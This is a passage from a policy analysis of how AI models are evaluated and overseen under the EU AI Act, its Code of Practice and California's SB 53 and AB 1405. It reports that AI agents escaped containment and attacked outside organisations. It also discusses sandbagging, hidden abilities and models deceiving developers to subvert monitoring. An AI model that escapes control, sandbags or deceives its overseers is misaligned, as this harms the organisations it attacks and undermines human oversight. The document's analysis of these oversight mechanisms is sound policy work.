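| 15 February | The two-week limit before release, by which the framework must be final in any case |
| 1 March | Testing ends, the model goes on sale, and the Model Report is due |

The framework is due on 1 February because the developer must confirm it within four weeks of notifying the Commission. The developer would have to set its risk tiers before the external evaluators had produced any results, though it could revise them later. The schedule also leaves no time to negotiate a contract, check backgrounds, write up the results or fix any problems the evaluators find.

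Most large developers can avoid the time pressure by notifying the Commission and looking for evaluators while the model is still in training. A developer that has a standing agreement with an evaluator does not need to issue a call for evaluators. Testing is harder to start early because it requires a nearly finished model, and late changes can mean that the results apply to a version nobody will use.

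### Access after release

Measure 3.5 creates a separate right of access once the model is on the market. The developer must give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators adequate access, free of charge, to the most capable version on sale and, where it exists, to the version with the fewest safeguards. It must also give them access to the chain of thought of both versions, if available. The developer can provide access through an online interface, on its own premises or hardware, or by letting anyone download the model.

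Evaluators apply, and the developer must publish its selection criteria. The developer may set stricter criteria for the version with fewer safeguards. This is reasonable because a model that never refuses a request is dangerous if misused.

The developer may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for their tests or for what they publish. For example, it could not sue a researcher or close the researcher's account over an embarrassing finding. This protection applies only if evaluators do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat, and if they follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing weaknesses. That procedure cannot let the developer delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, unless the case is exceptional, such as a finding that would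 itself help attackers.

Appendix 3.5 contains no such promise for evaluators who test models before release. They control the publication of their findings only within the confidentiality terms they have accepted.

### From the first draft to the final text

External testing was among the most disputed parts of the Code. The drafters published a first draft on 14 November 2024 and a second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The Decoder quotes the first draft as committing signatories to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and third parties.

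The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* was much narrower. It did not require outside assessment of a risk if the developer had the expertise to do the work itself and could show that its model added nothing to the risk from models already on the EU market.

In explaining the change, the drafters said developers had told them that there were too few evaluators, that the work might be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule could become a requirement for approval before launch. Others wanted mandatory testing. The drafters tried to reassure developers by pointing out that results were due only at release and that a company could disagree with them.

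In March 2025, the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, 2025) reversed the default by requiring signatories to obtain independent assessments before release unless the model was "sufficiently safe". The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, welcomed wording that made it harder for developers to exempt themselves, but thought the draft's safeguards were considerably weaker overall than those in the first draft. The law firm Slaughter and May reported in *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally* that some industry bodies called the external assessments "burdensome".

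Soder and Oueslati (2025), in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. They compared internal testing to writing and grading one's own exam, and pointed out that EU law already requires outside checks of boilers and syringes. They also argued that small European companies building on general-purpose AI models have no bargaining power to demand assurances from the developers.

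By contrast, Microsoft asked the drafters in *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* to make outside assessment optional, and to encourage it only when a model posed additional risks, the developer lacked expertise and a qualified assessor was available. It also objected to fixed qualifications for evaluators and to the draft's emphasis on deep access to models. The entry *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025) in the German Bundestag's lobby register records that Microsoft sent the paper to the economics ministry on 8 April 2025.

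Microsoft's legal argument has some merit, because Recital 114 allows for internal testing. Its argument about the shortage of evaluators is weaker. Exempting developers who search for an evaluator and fail to find one addresses the shortage directly, while making external testing optional would give new evaluators little reason to enter the market. A harder objection to answer is that nobody has good criteria for judging whether an external evaluation is valid, and a poor one could reassure people who would have been more sceptical of the developer's own figures.

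Lobbying continued until the end of the drafting. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) complained that the Commission had given a few leading US companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. Their article does not specifically discuss outside testing, where the companies did not get their main wish. The final Code, which Microsoft still signed, keeps outside testing as the default, and its example of a search for evaluators lasts four weeks, as Soder and Oueslati had proposed.

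The final wording eased some demands on developers. The third draft called for outside "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while Appendix 3.5 requires only the evaluations, so no outsider has to review the developer's wider reasoning about risk. The final text also dropped the second draft's assurances that evaluators working before release could report independently and would not face retaliation. For evaluators working after release, the final terms are better than those in the second draft, which had suggested a 60-day wait before publication.

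### How much access is "appropriate"?

The Code asks for "adequate" access, with particular kinds provided "as appropriate". It defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) tries to make these terms specific enough for an evaluator to put in a contract. It proposes three access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

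| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "best practice" | Questions and answers, chain of thought, a version without refusals, filters switched off | System prompt, topics in the training data, list of safeguards and how well they perform | At least 20 business days | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2, "state of the art" | Retraining on the evaluator's own data, probabilities of the model's outputs | Detailed methods of the internal tests, settings for tools | At least 20 business days | A significant jump in capability |
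| AL3, "more innovative" | The model's internal activations and gradients, direct access to the filters | Full internal test reports, detailed make-up of the training data | More than 20 business days | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

With deeper access, evaluators can learn more about what a model might do. Suppose a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing it, but one who has the output probabilities in AL2 can estimate directly how likely that answer is. Retraining the model gives a better idea of what it could do if someone modified it. Access to the internals in AL3 may reveal hidden abilities or sandbagging that questions and answers miss.

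Deeper access also carries risks. Output probabilities can help an outsider work out a model's size and architecture, and an evaluator who works for several developers may carry know-how from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly manage these risks with controlled interfaces that keep the parameters on their own servers, confidentiality agreements, and separation of duties. They conclude that AL2 is "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today. They also warn against treating the different kinds of access as interchangeable. Better information can partly compensate for having less time, but a full description of the training data will not reveal a backdoor that can be found only by inspecting the model's internals.

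Charnock and colleagues base their case for AL1 as the minimum partly on Measure 3.5. If developers must give outsiders the least guarded version of a model and its chain of thought after release, the security risk of doing so before release should be similar. This argument is persuasive, but the match they draw between the access levels and the Code's three standards is less convincing, because the Code's definition starts from the purpose of the test. If the attackers in a risk scenario know how to retrain a model, evaluators must match that ability, and AL1 would not be enough even for a minor update. They also accept that meeting "best practice" or the "state of the art" does not necessarily satisfy the Code.

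### What developers have given evaluators so far

In evaluations published up to the start of 2026, external evaluators had much less time than AL1 specifies. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had only a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, and that the UK AI Security Institute and the evaluation company Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 before the Code existed, but it released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after signing the Code. A week is a quarter of the Code's 20 business days. The shorter access does not prove a breach, because the 20-day figure is only an example, an exemption may have applied, and the AI Office was then giving signatories a year's leeway.

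External evaluators have received varying levels of access and information. OpenAI and Anthropic gave British and American government testers several versions of their safeguards, with details of how they worked and their known weaknesses. OpenAI gave the evaluation group METR a simple assurance that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires, and no outside evaluator that had tried full access to the internals of a closed model. Their study relied on public documents, so private arrangements may have gone further.

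The AI Office is in a better position to judge, because every Model Report must describe what the evaluators received or explain why there were no evaluators. The report's public summary does not have to include the description or the explanation.

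## The European Commission's power to test models itself

Until August 2026, the European Commission could examine a leading AI model only if the developer agreed. In May, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had volunteered to give the Commission access to a new model, GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Commission had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic about Mythos, a model at the centre of a debate over AI hacking, but still had no access to it. The UK AI Security Institute, which is outside the EU, had already tested Mythos.

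Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself, require changes or withdrawal, and fine the developer. It exercises most of these powers through the AI Office.

### From questions to fines

The Commission will usually start with a request for information. *Article 91* allows it to ask for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require, including evaluation results, and for anything else it needs to judge whether the developer complies. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the deadline and the fines for a false or incomplete answer. A developer's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

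Article 92 of the EU AI Act gives the European Commission the power to test models. The Commission's AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may then evaluate a model either to check compliance, if the answers to its Article 91 requests for information are insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk at EU level, if the model is classed as having systemic risk. It may investigate systemic risk without first requesting information. The main example of what might prompt such an investigation is a "qualified alert" from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts.

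Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request corrective measures from a developer. The Commission can ask the developer to comply with Article 53, or with Article 54, which requires developers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. If the Commission's own evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk, it can ask for safeguards against that risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

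Article 93 does not mention compliance with Article 55, which sets out the duties to test models and reduce systemic risk. If a developer's safeguards are weak, the Commission must therefore do its own evaluation before it can ask for better ones. The power to restrict or recall a model does not require an evaluation, only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". It would be odd if the Commission needed less evidence to recall a model than to ask for better safeguards, and a developer facing a recall without an evaluation would probably argue this in court.

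A developer that refuses a request under Article 93 risks a fine. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists four grounds: breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request for information properly, failing to carry out a measure under Article 93, and failing to give access for an evaluation. The developer must have acted intentionally or negligently. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million.

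### What the Commission can demand to see

Article 92 mentions access through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let software send a model questions and receive answers, and through "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* specifies what those means can be. The Commission adopted it on 20 July 2026, and it entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers took effect.

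The Commission may ask for access to the model's weights (its parameters), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may inspect and change the state of the system while the model is running. It may also demand every level of access that the developer gives its own employees. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, so testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice would not automatically justify demanding the weights.

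With deeper access to a model, evaluators can settle questions that they cannot settle through an API. The policy head of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives an example in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026). METR described its own tests of OpenAI's o3 as "not robust to sandbagging" because it could not see enough of the model's reasoning. With the weights and its own computers, the AI Office could check for sandbagging by retraining the model.

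The decision requesting access must set a deadline. It may also set minimum technical requirements, including for speed and throughput. Speed matters for testing agents, because a slow connection could allow only a few dozen long runs when the test needs thousands. The developer must not impose any limit that would "materially impede" the evaluation.

The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the Commission's testers do. Otherwise the developer could read the test questions and adjust the model before the next round. Switching off logging would also make it harder for the developer to detect a leak or misuse of its model through the Commission's access, so the regulation limits this power to what the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require.

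### Choosing the experts

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test a model on its behalf. These experts are separate from the external evaluators whom developers choose under the Code. The Commission normally issues a public call with selection criteria, and may build a standing list from the applicants for later evaluations. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly, or hire experts under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

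Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months. None of these ties automatically disqualifies an expert. For example, someone who did paid work for Google six months ago could still test an OpenAI model if the Commission considered them independent.

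Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency has a stricter rule, which restricts experts who have worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years. He does not want to copy it yet because so few people can do this work. He proposed letting experts come directly from AI companies until August 2028, with an automatic 12-month exclusion after that. This is sensible, since a strict rule today could leave the Commission with independent experts who have never tested a frontier model.

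A developer may object in writing to an expert. The objection does not suspend the evaluation, and the Commission may end the appointment in response only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the Act's criteria. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose circumstances have changed enough to cast serious doubt on their independence, or who fails to protect confidential information.

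### The developer's right to answer

Before fining a developer, the Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The reply may be up to 50 pages long, not counting annexes of evidence. The developer receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with other parties' secrets redacted. Its outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the rest of the evidence unredacted, but they may not share it with the developer.

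The Commission has five years from a breach, or from the end of a continuing one, to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five-year period, up to a total of ten years. If a developer breaks a rule on 1 June 2027 and the Commission first requests information about it on 1 June 2029, the deadline moves from June 2032 to June 2034. Further steps could extend it to June 2037, not counting any time spent in court.

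The Commission can act much faster by ordering interim measures, which can keep a model off the market. It may order them before opening formal proceedings when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding of an infringement, meaning that the evidence points to one at first sight.

The power to issue interim orders could be vulnerable in court. It appears in the implementing regulation but not in Articles 91, 92, 93 or 101, and an implementing regulation may add detail to a law but may not extend it. Disobeying an interim order is also not among the four grounds for a fine. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model and that the regulation only sets out how to do so in an emergency.

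### From the March draft to the final text

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026, and the Future of Life Institute responded in April. The institute supported the list of access rights, the power over logging, the interim measures and the five-year limits. The Commission kept all of these but did not adopt most of the institute's requests for stronger rules.

| What the institute asked for | The final regulation |
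|---|---|
| Declarations of interest from all experts | Requires them |
| A duty to remove an expert whose independence is compromised | Allows removal but does not require it |
| A 12-month ban on joining a developer after an evaluation | Contains no ban |
| Interim measures that also apply after proceedings have opened | Still limits them to the period before |
| Confidentiality for companies that complain about a developer whose model they use | Contains no specific protection |
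| Grounds and limits for periodic penalty payments, which build up until a company complies | Mentions the payments but gives neither |
| Enough testing time for the model's complexity and risk | Leaves the time to the Commission |
| Access to versions of the model without safeguards | Does not mention them |
| Published summaries of what evaluations found | Requires no publication |

The rules don't mention model versions without safeguards, but this may make little difference, because a filter that blocks the testers' questions could count as a constraint that impedes the evaluation. The lack of a duty to publish is more serious, because the Commission could test a model, find a dangerous ability, agree on a remedy with the developer and never tell the public.

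### Can the Commission test a model before its release?

The Act gives the Commission no general power to evaluate models before release, although Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it "can evaluate models before release".

Article 92 of the AI Act allows evaluations of "the general-purpose AI model concerned", which does not include a laboratory prototype. The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release (reproduced with *Recital 97* on artificialintelligenceact.eu). Article 2(8) also excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service (quoted in Apollo Research's analysis of internal AI use). Recital 25 confirms that this exclusion covers work on future products (artificialintelligenceact.eu).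 The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) likewise explains that a "provider" is someone who places a model on the market.

There are arguments for a wider reading. Some duties start during development, such as notifying the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold. The Commission has acknowledged this in a question-and-answer paper, according to Lexis+. The duty to notify would be hard to enforce if the Commission could not ask about models in training. This supports letting the Commission request information about an unfinished model, but testing one is a much bigger step.

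The implementing regulation refers to "preventing a general-purpose AI model from being made available on the market", which does not necessarily imply a power to act before launch. The Act uses "making available" for any commercial supply of a model and "placing on the market" only for the first supply, so an order against making a model available can apply to one already on sale.

A model's release date is not always obvious. A developer also places a model on the market by building it into its own product. The Commission interprets "placing on the market" broadly enough to include some internal uses, so it could claim a right to test a model that has not been publicly launched. Apollo Research considers the legal status of internal models uncertain.

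For an ordinary launch, the Commission cannot compel a test until the public can use the model. It can then ask what the developer did before release, but it needs the developer's agreement to test any earlier.

### The first requests

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI developers, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. The legal publisher Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August and describes two sets. One covered security, independent external evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to companies that had not published summaries of their training data, and also asked how they complied with copyright law.

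Accounts differ on how many companies received the requests. Mondaq reports that the copyright requests went to more than 30 companies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that about ten companies received the safety requests and about twenty the copyright requests, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Her figures fit better with AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, which gives "more than 30" as the total for both sets. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies were among the recipients.

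Along with the safety requests, the Commission sent guidance on how to conduct an external evaluation. Virkkunen said that such evaluations need expertise and enough time. The explicit duty to use outside experts is in the Code, so it is too simple to call this an obligation under the AI Act, as she has done, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

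OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced further questions. OpenAI's models had broken into the Hugging Face platform in July, and Anthropic had disclosed that a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which cites Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

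ECO reported on 9 November that the previous Friday the AI Office had sent the two companies specific questions about the incidents, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* places the contact in October. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the AI Office asked about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, and asked whether the EU was affected and what the companies had changed since. Virkkunen told journalists that the companies had reported incidents as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their agents were doing.

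In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson replied that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the answers.

The companies' best defence may be the exclusion for research and testing in Article 2(8), which lawyers quoted in the press believe puts these incidents outside the Act. This defence is weaker for any model that was already on the market when it escaped, because the exclusion covers only activity before a model is placed on the market. The exclusion also omits testing "in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape from a closed test does not easily fit that definition. Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as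 a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the Commission opens proceedings, whether the Act covers these incidents could matter more than the size of any fine.

### Thirty-six staff and sixty advisers

*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in late July. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure in a parliamentary reply in June, quoted in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* (Pisonero Hernández). She said the AI Office had more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. On the lower figure, the unit has fewer than four people for each of the ten or so companies that received safety requests. The staff have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare their own tests.

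In September the Commission was still building secure environments for those tests and was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about the environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

The European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who serve in a personal capacity for renewable 24-month terms. No more than three may be nationals of any one country. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh chairs the panel. Its members can alert the AI Office to systemic risks, advise on evaluation methods and submit a substantiated request for the Commission to seek information from a developer. They met on 9 October to discuss models escaping control, and later contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic.

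The panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped write the Code's safety chapter. They know better than almost anyone what its rules are meant to achieve, but they may be slow to conclude that the rules are flawed.

The Brussels Times reports that the Commission has also opened a tool for whistleblowers and a channel where businesses that build on a general-purpose model can report its developer if they suspect it of breaking the law.

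### Should the Commission use force early?

Events in 2026 give the Commission good reasons not to wait. It spent months negotiating for access to Mythos, found that the documents companies volunteered were inadequate, and read about some incidents in the news. Virkkunen argues that fierce competition may lead companies to release products they have not tested enough. Uuk adds that a faulty model can quickly harm the many businesses and users that depend on it.

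One argument for dialogue is the Commission's limited capacity. An evaluation unit of 36 people cannot examine every leading model in depth, and a developer could easily challenge a poor evaluation in court. Another argument is political, since President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and Bloomberg expects formal proceedings to increase the tension. Developers might also become less open about incidents if every report led to an investigation, though this argument is weaker for serious incidents, which the Act already obliges them to report.

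Before the Commission requests information, access or corrective measures, its AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If, in a dialogue about corrective measures, the developer offers safeguards against a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. Such a commitment could take effect much sooner than a contested order, and the Commission can reopen the case if the developer breaks it.

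Of the Commission's enforcement powers, the power to demand access to a model makes the most sense to use early. Ordering access to a model that is already on sale avoids most of the dispute over research and does not accuse the developer of anything. It would also show whether the AI Office can run a demanding test before an emergency requires one. Recalls and large fines can wait for stronger evidence, since a court defeat in the first case could weaken the Commission's position in every later one. The Commission still needs a ground for the evaluation. It will have one if the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic prove insufficient, and an alert from the scientific panel could provide another.

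## California: published safety reports and registered auditors

California relies mainly on developers publishing safety reports. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires the largest developers, when they release a model, to publish how they assess severe risks and what they found. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. Its reach is wide because 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). Unlike the European Commission, the state has no power under SB 53 to test a model itself. In September 2026 California added two laws on AI auditors, but developers are still not required to hire them.

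The state has twice come close to requiring audits. In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required outside safety audits of the largest developers, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). An early version of SB 53 required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed the requirement to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly committee analysis. Another Assembly analysis described the bill as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

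### What a developer must disclose

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers frontier models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). For example, a model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model because the total is 1.1 × 10^26, although neither stage crosses the threshold alone.

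| Document | Who must produce it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large frontier developers | Review at least once a year; publish material changes within 30 days | The public |
| Basic transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, within that report | Large frontier developers | By the same release | The public |
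| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | The state's Office of Emergency Services, in confidence |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same office, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour case |

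The safety framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, several of which concern evaluation. The developer must explain how it sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous capabilities, how it chooses safeguards based on the results, and how it reviews the results and safeguards before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house. It must also describe its use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the effectiveness of its safeguards. Other subjects include protecting unreleased models from theft, responding to incidents, and managing the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight.

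The basic transparency report contains little about safety. It gives the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, any restrictions, and a way to contact the developer. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, how much third-party evaluators took part, and whatever else it did to follow its framework. It can put all this in a system card, the document developers commonly publish with a new model.

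A developer may redact trade secrets and anything whose publication would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

California gives the public more information in one respect than the EU Code, which requires published summaries only in some cases. However, the Californian authorities receive much less than the AI Office because they are not sent an equivalent of the Model Report for a released model.

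The Office of Emergency Services receives some information about models that nobody outside the company can use. If a developer ran a new model in its own research for six months before launch, the office would receive, on the quarterly schedule, a summary of any risk assessment from that period.

### No required test, outside tester or passing result

All these duties require developers to describe and disclose their practices. SB 53 does not list any tests, set a minimum number of trials or mandate the elicitation that the EU Code requires. A developer could satisfy the act by assessing biological risk with either a hundred written questions or a month of laboratory work, if its framework allowed that method.

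A large developer must also disclose "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved", but one that used none can comply by saying so. The summary does not have to state how many days the evaluators had or which version of the model they saw. The act makes early outside testing easier, because giving a model to someone mainly to evaluate it does not count as deploying it and so does not trigger the transparency report.

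SB 53 does not block a release because of a bad result. If a developer finds that its model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon, the law requires it to publish a summary of that result. Only the developer's own framework could oblige it to withhold the model.

That obligation would be legally binding, because a large developer must comply with the framework it publishes. Making voluntary promises binding also gives developers a reason to promise less. A company that promises 20 days of outside testing for every model breaks the law if it allows only ten, while a competitor that promises to "consult external experts where appropriate" can skip outside testing. A developer can also change its framework and has up to 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It could weaken a promise shortly before a launch, and the public might learn of the change only afterwards.

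The penalties are small for large developers. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a false statement that the act forbids or breaks its own framework. For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of revenue, while the EU's maximum fine of 3% would be $600 million. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they too must publish the basic report and report incidents.

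The ban on materially false or misleading statements could be the act's most useful check on test results, but someone has to discover the falsehood. For now, a safety engineer is more likely than a state official to notice that a published summary leaves out a failed test. The act gives that engineer somewhere to take the evidence. It protects staff whose job involves the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a problem through it.

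### Which catastrophes count

SB 53 requires assessments only of catastrophic risk. It defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also come about in one of three ways:

1. The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
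2. The model carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".
3. The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The condition on human oversight leaves a large gap. If a criminal gang directs a model step by step through an attack on a power grid, the definition excludes the harm, however large, unless the model also escapes someone's control. The EU Code covers such an attack under cyber offence. It also requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, which is not on California's list.

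### What the first year showed

A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), examined how California should implement the act. One of its writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has moved to the Office of Emergency Services.

Under the theory behind SB 53, regulating early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The act is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by having companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies verify the companies' claims. In practice, the statute relies much more on trust than on verification, since the state mostly reads incident reports and confidential summaries, and sues.

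Ziosi and colleagues found that risks which were hypothetical when the act passed had since been documented. Models had exploited previously unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. They concluded that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also noted that the state has yet to settle how detailed a safety framework must be. Until it does, a developer can comply with a fairly vague framework.

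The break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents in 2026 showed how little a developer must report. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first is unauthorised access to, or alteration or theft of, a model's weights that leads to death or bodily injury. The second is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The third is a loss of control that causes death or injury. CalMatters describes the threshold in roughly these terms, but the fourth kind requires no injury. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

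An agent that breaks into another company's servers without hurting anyone meets none of the first three definitions unless the damage is enormous. It meets the fourth only if it also deceived its developer in the process, and even then the developer could argue that the incident did not increase catastrophic risk. A company could therefore read the law in good faith and decide that it had nothing to report.

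From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about incidents every year. By the same date, the Department of Technology must advise whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developer. It should seriously consider changing them if OpenAI's flagship model of 2025 did fall below the threshold.

SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws intact, and the state has not relied on it alone. In November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI to hold it responsible for cyberattacks by its agents, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

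### AB 1405: registration for auditors

On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed two laws that could eventually provide the missing outside check. The first, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs in order to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed its safety framework would probably qualify, because SB 53 requires developers to follow their frameworks. Testing how well a new model hacks might not qualify, because it examines the model rather than the company's controls. If it does not, a specialist laboratory could evaluate models in California without registering as an auditor.

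Registration resembles a business licence more than accreditation. It requires no examination or minimum experience, although an auditor must assign people who collectively have the skills for the job. The auditor gives its name, its qualifications, the state laws it audits against, a description of its services and a standard operating procedure. The procedure must cite any standards the auditor uses and explain the basis for its claims of accuracy. The agency publishes this information with a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

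The independence rules are more demanding:

- An auditor may not have a financial, business, employment or other tie that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit does not count as such a tie.
- It may not audit its own work. A consultancy that designed a developer's incident procedure could not later audit that procedure.
- It may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
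- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.

An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit. The final version lets auditors apply for a job with the developer right after signing a report, so auditors who want such a job have a reason to be lenient.

Each audit report must set out its scope, aims, results and supporting evidence and, where appropriate, suggest a remedy for each deficiency. It must state whether the client followed the internal safety standards within the audit's scope. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in access. This matters because a clean report means little if the auditor saw only what the developer chose to show. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least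 ten years.

However, the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require either of them to publish it or send it to the state. A developer can therefore usually keep unfavorable findings private.

Licensed accountants can instead meet the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's own standards, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates complaints against them. Accountants have long experience of policing conflicts of interest but less experience of evaluating neural networks, so the big firms will need to hire or borrow technical staff.

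Anyone may report an auditor's misconduct to the agency, which can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry after giving it a chance to fix the problem, and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the scheme would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). Registration fees may not exceed the reasonable costs of running the scheme.

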